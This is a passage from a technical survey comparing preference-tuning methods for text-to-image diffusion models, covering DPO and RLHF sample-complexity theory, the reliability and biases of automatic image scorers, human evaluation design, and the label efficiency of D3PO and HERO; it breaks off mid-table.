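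When ties were excluded, human raters preferred the corrected model to the uncorrected mixture in 54.1% of comparisons, with a confidence interval from 50.4% to 57.7%. They also preferred the model with 5,000 human labels to the corrected model in 54.0% of comparisons, whereas PickScore ranked the corrected model higher. The correction therefore seems to reduce the number of human labels needed, but not quite fourfold. The reduction also depends on using a labeller that has not learned from the same human labels, since one that had would reproduce them and leave nothing to correct. When the image model labelled its own data, the correction raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84.

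## What statistical theory says about the number of comparisons needed

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF holds for an ideal generator and does not show how many comparisons are needed. Since 2024, several groups have analyzed what happens when models and data are limited. They mostly had language models in mind and studied simplified problems. In a bandit, the generator makes a single choice among options with fixed rewards. In a linear model, an option's reward is a weighted sum of numbers that describe it, called features.

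### When a model cannot represent the answer

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, first assume unlimited comparisons, so that only the limits of the models matter. Their central concept is realisability. The true reward is realisable if some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces it. A policy is a generator's probability distribution over outputs, and the best policy is realisable if some setting of the generator's parameters reproduces it. They score each method by its true reward minus the KL penalty. Online DPO here means DPO that keeps receiving new, genuine judgements on the current model's outputs.

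| True reward realisable? | Best policy realisable? | Better method | What online DPO can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie, both optimal | Change the speed of training |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie | May fail to close the gap |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie | Nothing to add, as offline DPO is already optimal |
| No | No | Tie if both models have the same limits, otherwise either | Can beat both |

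One of their examples explains most of the table. Suppose a generator can make three pictures, A, B and C, with true rewards of 12, 12 and 0. The reference model makes each a third of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The features of C lie halfway between those of A and B, which leaves the generator with one adjustable number $x$. It produces A, B and C in the proportions $e^{x/2} : e^{-x/2} : 1$, with $x$ between $-4$ and 4. It can therefore favour A over B or B over A, but it can't make both more likely than C.

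RLHF learns the rewards correctly and then searches for the best policy available. This means sacrificing B, one of the two good pictures. Setting $x$ to 4, for example, yields A 87% of the time, B 2% and C 12%, for a score of 9.9. DPO stays at $x = 0$, because comparisons of A with C push $x$ up, comparisons of B with C push it down by the same amount, and comparisons of A with B hold it at zero. The generator therefore still makes C, the bad picture, a third of the time and scores 8. New comparisons don't help, because their effects on $x$ also cancel. Shi and colleagues prove this for a sampler called PILAF, which chooses pairs so that online DPO approximates the RLHF objective as closely as possible.

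In the next case, the reward model is limited instead of the generator. The generator can represent anything, but the reward model must give C the average of its scores for A and B. It fits the comparisons best by giving all three pictures the same score. RLHF then has no reward differences to optimise and stays at 8, while DPO reaches the optimum of 11.6.

If both models have the same limitation, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can do better than either. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, RLHF and offline DPO both generate A about 59% of the time and score 15.6, while online DPO generates it 87% of the time and scores 20.3. As online DPO generates A more often, comparisons that include A make up more of the data, and comparisons of B with C, which push the model in the opposite direction, become rare.

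Shi and colleagues argue that a generator is more likely than a reward model of the same size to lack the capacity its task requires. A generator that builds its output in steps must account at every step for how good the final result is likely to be, while a reward model only has to score the finished output. The same requirement applies to a diffusion model, which must account for the $\beta\log Z(s)$ term that D3PO's loss leaves out. This favours RLHF, but only where a good reward model can be learned.

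Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, used an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better than DPO when half of the generator's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when the reward model was weakened.

### A reward that depends on few features

With a limited number of comparisons, the question is how fast the error in the learned reward falls. Shi and colleagues measure it on the $n$ pairs in the dataset:

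$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(r^*(x_w^i)-r^*(x_l^i)\big)-\big(\hat r(x_w^i)-\hat r(x_l^i)\big)\Big]^2$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is the learned one, either a reward model's score or DPO's implicit reward.

In a one-step linear bandit, they find no difference in the number of comparisons needed, because the reward model and the generator have to learn the same weights. The gap appears when the output has two steps. In their example, the reward for the first step depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this by looking for a solution with few non-zero weights. The generator can't, because its first step also has to reflect the expected value of the second. That value depends on the reference model as well as the reward, and it spreads over all the features. The resulting errors are of order

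$$\text{sparse reward learning: } \frac{k\log d}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}$$

Without the unknown constants, the ratio of the two is $d/(k\log d)$. For $d = 10{,}000$, the natural logarithm is 9.21.

| Features that matter ($k$) | Share of all features | $k\log d$ | Advantage of sparse reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 461 | 22 times |
| 500 | 5% | 4,605 | 2.2 times |
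| 1,086 | 10.9% | 10,000 | none |

The larger advantage requires a very simple reward. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement by Yao, He and Gastpar, who found that an effective reward model built on frozen features could have a share of 4.2% to 7.5%. With 10,000 features, the advantage is then 1.4 to 2.6 times. At a fixed share of 5%, the advantage is $20/\log d$, which shrinks as the number of features grows.

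A more serious restriction is that the theorem's lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, which here means 100 million comparisons, about 730 times as many as in the ImageReward dataset. The $k\log d/n$ rate also requires a search over subsets of features, which takes too much computation at this scale. For the practical alternative, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, Shi and colleagues guarantee only an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With $k=500$ and 100 million comparisons, that is 0.0068, whereas $d/n$ is 0.0001. The guarantee is smaller than $d/n$ only below about 22,000 comparisons, where the lower bound for DPO does not apply. The practical method may do much better than its guarantee, but the theorem proves an advantage only for the subset search.

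Developers usually train reward models without a sparsity penalty. In the linear setting, a reward model trained this way has the same $d/n$ guarantee as DPO. A neural network may still tend to learn simple rules without such a penalty, and some of the experimental evidence suggests this. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, and the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

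### Counting the dimensions of the reward and the generator

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, don't assume a sparse reward. They let the reward have $d_R$ features and the generator $d_P$, and they measure how far the average true reward falls short of the best possible, with rewards between 0 and 1. If both models are realisable and training finds the exact optimum, the shortfalls are of order

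$$\text{RLHF: } \beta D+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \beta D+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the generator with the highest reward and the reference model. The term $\beta D$ is the price of staying close to the reference. RLHF can reduce it by choosing a small $\beta$. DPO faces a trade-off, because a small $\beta$ inflates its other term. Setting $\beta$ to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ balances the two and, if $D$ is treated as a constant, gives DPO a shortfall of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$.

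Which method needs fewer comparisons then depends on which model has more features. Suppose the reward model has 2,500 features and the generator has 10,000. Ignoring constants, RLHF needs 250,000 comparisons to reach a shortfall of 0.1, and DPO needs a million. Halving the shortfall quadruples the number of comparisons for both methods.

If the reward model can't represent the true reward, however, RLHF has an additional error that more comparisons can't remove. The corresponding term for DPO is proportional to $\beta$, so it shrinks as $\beta$ does. This matches the case in Shi and colleagues' table that favours DPO. But a smaller $\beta$ also makes $d_P/(\beta n)$ larger, so DPO needs more comparisons to benefit.

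Nobody knows what values $d_R$ and $d_P$ should take for an image model, because they count features in a linear formula, not parameters in a neural network. If a developer builds the reward model from the same network as the generator, $d_R$ and $d_P$ may be equal, in which case Nika and colleagues' bounds favour neither method. Shi and colleagues designed their two-step example to show that a gap between the methods can remain even then.

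### Judging may be easier to learn than making

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and that generating new outputs for it to score adds none. They prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optima for any number of comparisons if the reward model and the generator can represent the same set of rewards. Even so, RLHF's two-stage training usually does better in practice.

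To find out why, Swamy and colleagues compared the two on a summarisation task with the Pythia language models. Both versions used the same starting model, human comparisons and DPO loss. The first version trained directly on the comparisons. The second used them to train a reward model, ranked 25 new summaries per prompt with it, and then ran DPO on the best and worst of them. By the four-way test, the second version uses a learned scorer to label its data. Its summaries won more often when GPT-4o, a commercial language model, was the judge, and the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data.

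They think this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model learns a fairly simple rule. The second stage then only has to search the generators that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO searches all generators.

If this explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear on tasks where judging an output is as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarization. When the summaries were only two words long, the gain from the reward model fell to about one percentage point. It disappeared when the score was ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference text. A model can judge by that standard only if it knows the reference text, and then it could simply write it out. They also found that a reward model much smaller than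 the generator worked nearly as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging is the simpler task.

Almost tripling the number of prompts that the reward model labelled barely changed the result, so more training data was not the reason. Still, Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, not as proven.

Judging pictures may also be easier than generating them, since noticing a sixth finger seems easier than drawing a hand with five. If so, a reward model would learn more from a small set of human labels than a direct method would. But a 10-point gap in win rate doesn't show how many more comparisons DPO would have needed to catch up.

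### Why it matters which pictures people compare

A comparison is useful only if it concerns outputs the trained model might produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures this by coverage, the largest ratio of the trained model's probability of an output to the reference model's. If the reference model makes a picture once in 1,000 tries and the trained model makes it half the time, the ratio for that picture is 500.

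The shortfall of each method is at most $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's outputs and $C$ is the largest ratio of a generator's probability of producing a picture to the reference model's. For RLHF, $C$ covers only generators within a certain KL divergence of the reference. For DPO, it covers all possible generators, so it is never smaller and can be far larger. DPO's $C$ is small only if the reference model produces every possible picture reasonably often.

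Their counterexample has three possible images, of which the reference model produces only two. If it produces each of those half the time, people like them equally, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the reference model is already optimal. If the implicit reward of both images is then 0.1 too low, the difference between them is still correct, so the DPO loss doesn't change. But each image's probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.1/0.1}=0.37$ and falls from 50% to 18%. The remaining 63% goes to the third image, which nobody has compared with the other two.

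Diffusion-DPO's loss has a milder form of the same weakness. RLHF's KL penalty prevents it, because the penalty is computed on outputs the model generates during training. If the reward model's scores can't exceed $R'$ in absolute value, the KL divergence from the reference model stays below $2R'/\beta$.

That penalty requires generated outputs but no human labels, so DPO can use it too. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to the original comparisons and calculates the KL penalty on new, unlabelled outputs. On a summarisation task, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 when trained with HyPO, and 44.4% when trained with ordinary DPO. More computing can therefore replace some labels. However, Swamy and colleagues point out that such a penalty doesn't fully close the gap with two-stage training.

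Collecting new human judgements during training is a different remedy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse DPO in rounds. In each round, the current model generates pairs, people label them, and DPO trains on the new batch. Let $C$ measure how badly the outputs of generators up to a distance $R$ from the ideal one can cover it, and let $\epsilon$ be the error allowed in the final parameters. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the number of comparisons is

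$$\text{offline: at least } \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}\qquad\qquad \text{online: about } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)$$

Poor coverage makes every comparison less informative in offline training, but in online training it does so mainly at the start. Once an initial batch of roughly $C$ comparisons has moved the model closer to the ideal, its own outputs become more informative, and the next batch moves it closer still.

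With $R=5$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $C=1{,}000$, offline DPO needs 100,000 comparisons, while online DPO needs about 3,900, spread over roughly four rounds. If $C$ is only 20, offline DPO needs 2,000 and online DPO needs 2,500. Fresh labels are therefore most useful when the starting model rarely produces what people want. If it already does so fairly often, a fixed dataset may be just as good.

Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, Kim and colleagues find that the batches don't need to be the same size. Large batches help most at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters. They also propose a version that needs only two rounds and whose total number of comparisons doesn't depend on $C$. Half of its comparisons come from an optimal experimental design, a set of options chosen in advance to be as informative as possible. FiFA, a method for shrinking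 image preference datasets, uses the same idea.

All these savings depend on every new label reflecting the preferences the model is supposed to learn. If the labels come from a reward model, the generator converges to the reward model's preferences instead.

### From linear models to images

No published bound appears to give the number of human comparisons that Diffusion-DPO or D3PO needs. The closest result, in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024), bounds how far a diffusion model trained on pairwise preferences can fall short of the optimum. The bound depends on the smaller number of dimensions in which the data vary, not on the full size of each data point, and it matches the bound for numerical ratings. But that method estimates a reward and then generates outputs conditioned on it, so it belongs with the two-stage methods.

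Other theoretical work on diffusion models addresses different questions. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) shows that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises a KL divergence between the ideal model's denoising paths and the trained model's. This result identifies the training target but not how many labels are needed to reach it. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which trains on groups of images scored by a reward model, includes a bound that relies on an approximation to the images' probabilities, and describes it as useful intuition and not an exact guarantee.

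Diffusion-DPO also has to approximate these probabilities. This approximation would leave some error even with unlimited comparisons, and the bounds for bandits don't include that error. The bounds also omit constants, which could easily outweigh a twofold advantage.

For image models, the theory is therefore better at predicting which conditions matter than how many labels are needed. Coverage is the clearest example. When Diffusion-DPO trains on another generator's pairs, the coverage that matters is that generator's, as Kim and colleagues note for offline data in general. An old dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons but few that resemble a newer model's images. D3PO is closer to the online setting because its pairs come from the model itself. Empirical comparisons are needed to determine how much this matters in practice.

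## How success is measured

Most papers on image models measure success with an automatic scorer. Pham and colleagues, for example, graded their models with PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward on PartiPrompts, a standard list of about 1,600 prompts. They left out the CLIP score, which can be high even for unrealistic images, and aesthetic predictors, which don't use the prompt.

Scorers trained on human choices have largely replaced FID, a statistic that compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) compared nine model settings by human preference and by FID. The correlation was −0.900, so FID ranked the settings in nearly the reverse order of human preference. The paper's own scorer, PickScore, had a correlation of 0.917 with human preference.

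### What the scorers learned from

Kirstain and colleagues built a web app in which volunteers typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 people without special training in art to rank groups of images for *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2). Its 645,090 training comparisons come from 107,515 rankings of four images each. ImageReward's annotators also ranked images. Xu and colleagues asked them to consider fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the prompt, while Wu and colleagues also encouraged their annotators to use personal taste.

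For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each newly annotated pair and trained only on pairs where agreement was very high. HPSv3 therefore draws on millions of individual judgements. Its training set of 1.5 million pairs also includes 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPSv2's dataset and 120,000 from ImageReward's.

UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that can pick the better of two images or rate a single image. Wang, Zang and colleagues trained it on 236,000 examples, most of which concern video or questions about images (*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, 2025). For the much simpler LAION aesthetic score, Schuhmann fitted a linear formula that uses CLIP's representation of an image to predict how much people would like it (*LAION-Aesthetics*, 2022).

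| Scorer | Human judgements | Usual scale | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 app users | About 20 to 23 | 70.5%, counting ties | 68.0% for outside raters |
| HPSv2 | 645,090 comparisons by paid annotators | Averages of 23 to 28 for models of 2023 | 83.3% | 78.1% |
| HPSv3 | 1.5 million pairs, many judged by 9 to 19 people | Averages of −0.24 to 10.55 | 76.9% | No comparable figure |
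| ImageReward | 136,892 expert comparisons, including test pairs | About −2 to +2 | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| UnifiedReward | For image generation, 36,000 pairs and 32,700 rated images | No fixed scale | 70.9% on GenAI-Bench, without ties | No comparable figure |
| LAION aesthetic score | Ratings of about 440,000 images | 1 to 10 | 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic, equal to guessing | No comparable figure |

The ImageReward range from *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025) applies to single images. The six models that Xu and colleagues compared had average scores between −1.24 and 0.26. Scales also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues report a PickScore of 57.82 for SDXL, while most papers report about 22, so only differences within one paper are safe to compare.

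### How far they agree with people

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5% accuracy superhuman, but the human raters were the researchers' friends and coworkers, who had to guess what the app's users had in mind when they wrote their prompts. Random guessing would score 56.8% on this test because a tie earns half a point when only the label or only the prediction is a tie. With 500 test pairs, each accuracy is uncertain by up to 4 percentage points, so PickScore's 2.5-point lead over the raters could be chance.

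A scorer can still predict one person's choice better than another person can, because it learns an average over many people. In HPSv2's test, two people agreed 78.1% of the time, while one person agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. HPSv2 scored 83.3%, between those two rates.

These figures depend heavily on which images people compare. Wu and colleagues found 93.1% agreement when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker model. Agreement fell to 65.2% when Stable Diffusion 2.0 was compared with the similar version 1.4. A preference-tuning experiment compares a model with a slightly altered copy of itself, which resembles the second case, so HPSv2's accuracy there is probably well below 83.3%.

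Scorers also do best on test pairs from their own dataset. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's architecture separately on each of three older datasets. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6% of Pick-a-Pic's test choices, while the other two each predicted 64.4%. On ImageReward's test pairs, the version trained on ImageReward's data scored 65.5%, and the other two scored 62.6% and 61.0%. On GenAI-Bench, a separate collection of human choices, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all scored between 65.0% and 68.4%.

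Ranking whole models is easier than judging pairs of images, because random errors cancel over thousands of images. Across 11 generators, Ma and colleagues measured rank correlations with human judgement of 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward. But the LAION score, which does no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic pairs, reached 0.76. So a scorer can apparently rank very different generators well and still be useless for close comparisons. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that shifts every image's score in the same direction.

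### Reading a small gain

PickScore multiplies the similarity between CLIP's representations of the prompt and the image by a learned temperature of about 100, so a similarity of 0.21 becomes a score of 21. The code in Hugging Face's *Model Card for PickScore v1* applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the scores of two images, so the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring image is the sigmoid of the gap between the scores. A gap of 0.1 gives a probability of 52.5%, and a gap of 0.5 gives 62%. If a paper lists scores such as 0.2177, the gap must be multiplied by 100 before taking the sigmoid.

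Three results from the preceding sections have both a PickScore gap and a human win rate. The first two come from Pham and colleagues' experiments with machine labels, and the third comes from the ToPO study.

| Comparison | PickScore gap | Predicted preference | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected over uncorrected machine labels | 0.20 | 55.0% | 54.1% |
| Corrected machine labels over 5,000 human labels | 0.03 | 50.7% | 46.0% |
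| ToPO over Diffusion-DPO, on SDXL | 0.01 | 50.2% | 63.3% |

The prediction was good in the first case, slightly on the wrong side of 50% in the second, and far too low in the third. The conversion is also approximate, because papers give the average gap, and the sigmoid of an average is not the average of the sigmoids. If half the prompts had a gap of +1.2 and half had −0.8, the average gap of 0.2 would convert to 55.0%, but averaging the predicted preferences for each prompt would give 53.9%.

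Many papers report a win rate calculated from a scorer's outputs, which is the share of prompts on which one model's image scores higher than the other's. This can greatly overstate the difference people would see. If a model's PickScore rises by just 0.05 on every prompt, its win rate is 100%, even though PickScore predicts that people would choose the new image only 51% of the time.

The same conversion doesn't directly apply to the HPS scorers. Published HPSv2 scores use a fixed factor of 100 in place of the learned temperature. HPSv3 estimates a score and an uncertainty for each image, and its predicted preference depends on both.

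### Circular evaluation

The usual circle in this field has four steps:

1. Users of the Pick-a-Pic app choose between images.
2. PickScore trains on their choices.
3. A generator trains on the same choices, for example with Diffusion-DPO.
4. PickScore grades the generator.

Suppose the app's users pick the more vivid of two otherwise equal images 60% of the time. PickScore learns to score vivid images higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. Training the generator on the same choices makes its images more vivid, which raises its score by up to 0.41, twice the gain in the first row of the table above. People who don't share the users' taste for vivid colour would see no improvement. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains on Pick-a-Pic and evaluates on its held-out test split. Using held-out prompts guards against memorisation, but the test labels still reflect the same taste.

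Such a score can show whether the generator has learned the preferences in its training data, which is a fair test of a learning algorithm. But it is weak evidence that anyone else would prefer the images.

Using the same scorer to select training data and measure success adds a second source of circularity. FiFA uses PickScore to help choose pairs, and some methods that train on real images have used it to select their photographs. The generator then learns mainly from examples for which the scorer already gives a clear preference or rating.

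Grading a model with a different scorer from the one that selected its training data avoids direct circularity. Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward to pick the best and worst of ten candidate images per prompt, trained SDXL-Turbo (a faster version of SDXL) on 14,000 such pairs with DPO, and graded it with three other scorers. ImageReward rose from 0.82 to 1.05 and HPSv2 from 29.37 to 32.44, compared with 0.93 and 30.03 after training on Pick-a-Pic's human labels. UnifiedReward's choices may be better training data, or the pairs may have helped because they came from the model's own outputs, which improves coverage. Biases shared by all the scorers would produce the same pattern.

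There is some evidence that scorers share biases. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, found that training on pairs chosen by HPSv2 also gave unusually good results under other public scorers, and suggests these biases as the reason. Some scorers also share data. A paper that trains on Pick-a-Pic and grades with PickScore and HPSv3 uses two scorers that learned partly from its own training set. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs from HPSv3's dataset as winning images and includes HPSv3 among its graders.

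In other cases the scores hardly agree. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) tested three ways of choosing the starting noise for an image. These methods raised the HPSv2 score on 52% to 58% of prompts, but raised both HPSv2 and ImageReward on only 26% to 30%, close to the 26% to 29% expected if ImageReward had risen on a random half of the prompts.

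### What raises a score besides quality

Stronger classifier-free guidance is an easy way to raise most scores. *Guidance Matters* (2026) generated an astronaut on a horse with SDXL at guidance scales from 5.5 to 20. The HPSv2 score rose from 31.45 to 32.60, even as the stronger guidance began to damage the image. On a set of Pick-a-Pic prompts, every score except PickScore and the LAION score kept favouring stronger guidance. Users of the Pick-a-Pic app also usually preferred images generated at a scale of 9 to those generated at 3, but the HPSv2 score seems to keep rising after the images start to get worse.

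The paper corrects for this by calculating how much of a method's effect amounts to extra guidance, then comparing the method with ordinary guidance at the same strength. All the methods it tested won less often under this comparison. These methods change only how images are generated, but the check would also suit preference tuning. A tuned model may have learned to produce the vivid, high-contrast look of strong guidance. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) also lists brightness and contrast among the features a generator can exploit to raise its score.

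Attractive faces also raise reward model scores. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, altered 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 face images and scored the 16,000 results. Attractiveness was the attribute that correlated most strongly with scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). Its correlation with ImageReward scores was 0.30, and three other attributes correlated more strongly. In one example, a visibly flawed image of an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 20.52 on PickScore, while an image of an unattractive face from GPT-Image-2, a far stronger model from 2026, scored 20.03. That gap predicts that 62% of people would prefer the flawed image.

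In the same paper, people also ranked attractive faces higher, even when asked to judge only image quality. The scorer may therefore be predicting preference correctly, and the mistake would be to treat preference as quality. This matters most when a user wants an unconventional image. *Position* (2025) reports that reward models give lower scores to images that faithfully follow prompts for unusual aesthetics, and score historically important artworks far below AI-generated pictures. The LAION score has a narrower bias, which Ma and colleagues describe as a strong preference for oil paintings.

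Harder optimisation makes these biases more visible. Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to choose the best of 100 images for each prompt, and people preferred the chosen image to an ordinary one 71.4% of the time. Ma and colleagues optimised harder by repeatedly choosing the best image, adding noise to it and generating new versions. When they used PickScore to choose, the images became oversaturated and drifted from the prompt. Neither experiment trained a model on PickScore, so selection alone was enough to expose the biases. Training on a reward can also narrow the range of styles, as Chen and colleagues observed with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

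### What a sound human study needs

Raters should not know which model made which image, and the images should appear in random order. Both models should use the same prompts and comparable guidance, and nobody should hand-pick the best images beforehand. The question put to raters can also affect the results. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Attractiveness influenced the rankings under both instructions, but more strongly under the second ($p = 0.028$). A paper should therefore state the exact question raters answered.

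The number of comparisons determines how small a difference a study can detect. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points to either side, where $n$ is the number of independent comparisons. That is 9.8 points for 100 comparisons, 4.9 for 400 and 3.1 for 1,000. A study needs about 115 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 63%, and about 1,200 to have the same chance of detecting one of 54%.

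Answers about the same pair of images are not independent. Suppose ten people each judge the same 100 pairs, and any two of them agree 65% of the time, as ImageReward's annotators did. If each model wins about half the time overall, the correlation between two people's answers is $2 \times 0.65 - 1 = 0.3$. The 1,000 answers then carry as much information as $1000/(1 + 9 \times 0.3)$, or about 270, independent ones, and the margin of error is 6 points instead of 3.1. New prompts usually add more information than extra raters on old ones. One person's answers can also be correlated, which is why Mannering and colleagues averaged each participant's answers before testing for an effect.

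The prompts should be numerous and varied. Wu and colleagues found that the 200 prompts in DrawBench were too few for stable average scores, and used 3,200 prompts in four styles for their own benchmark. They also point out that more than a third of Pick-a-Pic's comparisons use prompts that occur over 50 times each, so a random sample may cover fewer subjects than its size suggests.

Raters need a way to declare a tie. Kirstain and colleagues tried several designs and found that raters agreed more when choosing between two images with a tie option than between two or four images without one. Papers differ in how they count ties. If a model wins 40 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30, its win rate is 40% of all comparisons, 55% with ties counted as half, or 57% with ties left out. Reporting only the 57% would hide that raters saw no clear difference in 30% of the pairs.

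## Learning a single task or one person's taste from few judgements

Some goals, such as normal hands or one user's unusual taste, have no ready-made scorer, so people have to judge the images. Whether this is practical depends largely on how many labels are needed. D3PO and HERO retrain an image model for one such goal using about 500 to 40,000 labels that people give during training. Personalisation methods such as PPD need as few as four comparisons from a new user, but they first train on hundreds of thousands of comparisons by other people.

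### What D3PO needed

Yang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for three goals, using human labels collected during training. An epoch here is one round of generating images, judging them and training on the judgements.

| Goal | Human labels | People judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hands | 1,000 marks in each of 5 epochs, 5,000 in all | Not stated | 33.3% of hands normal |
| Safe images | 1,000 marks in each of 10 epochs, 10,000 in all | One annotator and one checker | Consistently safe images for 14 suggestive prompts |
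| Match with the prompt | 4,000 comparisons in each of 10 epochs, 40,000 in all | 16 evaluators | Raters chose D3PO's image 55.7% of the time among four models |

The hand experiment used the single prompt "1 hand" and groups of seven images generated from the same starting noise. A person marked the deformed hands, and training treated the unmarked images as better than the marked ones. A group with three normal and four deformed hands can supply 12 preference pairs from seven simple decisions.

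Many of the early labels contributed nothing to training, because a group of seven deformed hands supplies no pairs. In later measurements for the HERO paper, the untuned model drew a normal hand 11.9% of the time. If the images in a group were independent, about 41% of groups ($0.881^7$) would contain no normal hand, and the shared starting noise probably makes the real share higher.

After each epoch, the tuned model became the new reference model, so the KL penalty behind D3PO's loss limited how far the model could move in one epoch but not over the whole run. Yang and colleagues tracked progress with the same marks they used for training, so no separate panel checked the hands. Training and testing also used the same prompt, so it is unclear whether hands improved in ordinary pictures of people. In another experiment, D3PO reduced deformed bodies in anime characters generated by a different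 model, Anything v5, with most of the improvement in the early epochs.

The third experiment had a broader goal and a better test. Its prompts came from a pool of 10,000 prompts in the ImageReward dataset, so each came up about four times during training. Five new raters then compared images from four models on 300 prompts and chose the one that best matched the text. One of the models was trained with reward-weighted tuning, which uses a reward model to weight each training image. The raters picked D3PO 55.7% of the time, reward-weighted tuning 18.7%, the untuned model 14.7%, and a model fine-tuned only on the preferred images 11%.

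If people chose at random among the four options, each model would get about 25%. The percentages correspond to 167, 56, 44 and 33 of the 300 prompts. If people chose only between D3PO and the untuned model, and the ratio between the two stayed the same, D3PO would win on 79% of prompts. That is a large improvement, and because people both labelled the data and judged the results, it passes the four-way test in full.

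Fine-tuning on the preferred images didn't help, although it raised the average ImageReward score slightly, from 0.04 to 0.08. Each preferred image was only the better of two that the model had produced, so copying it gave the model little to learn. D3PO also used the rejected images.

However, D3PO used a substantial number of comparisons, 40,000, to improve one version of one model. That is 29% of the number of pairs in the ImageReward dataset, which was used to train a scorer that anyone can reuse.

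### How HERO uses its labels

Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, set out to reduce the number of live labels. Their method works in rounds:

1. The model generates a batch of 64 or 128 images for one prompt.
2. A person marks each image as good or bad and picks the single best one.
3. A small embedding network, which turns an image's latent into a list of 4,096 numbers, trains on these marks.
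4. Each image receives a reward equal to its similarity to the best image, measured on those lists.
5. A reinforcement-learning update makes the denoising steps behind high-reward images more likely.
6. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good images.

The embedding network learns by contrast, which means that it pulls good images towards the best one and pushes bad images away. Let $b$, $g$ and $n$ be the network's outputs for the best image, a good image and a bad image. $S$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The loss is

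$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\max\big\{S(b,n)-S(b,g)+0.5,\;0\big\}$$

The paper prints the two similarities in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that would push good images away from the best one. Suppose a good image has a similarity of 0.7 to the best one and a bad image has 0.4. The loss is $0.4-0.7+0.5=0.2$, so training keeps separating them. Once the similarities reach 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is zero.

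This turns simple marks into graded rewards. Two images that the person marked as good might receive rewards of 0.95 and 0.6, depending on how closely they resemble the favourite. HERO then updates the model with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method similar to that of Fan and colleagues. DDPO limits how much a single update can change the model, and HERO applies it only to the last few denoising steps. In the hand experiment, using five steps instead of all 20 reduced training time from about 595 to 150 seconds per epoch.

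For the next batch, half of the images start near the noise that produced the best image, and the rest start near the noises that produced all the good ones. Each new starting noise has a correlation of about 0.95 with an old one, but the images still differ because the sampler adds fresh noise at later steps. After tuning, users generate images with the tuned model from these saved starting noises, so HERO's success rates measure the tuned weights and the selected noise together.

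### Is HERO four times as efficient?

HERO reached about the same share of normal hands as D3PO with under a quarter of the marks.

| Method | Human input | Normal hands |
|---|---|---|
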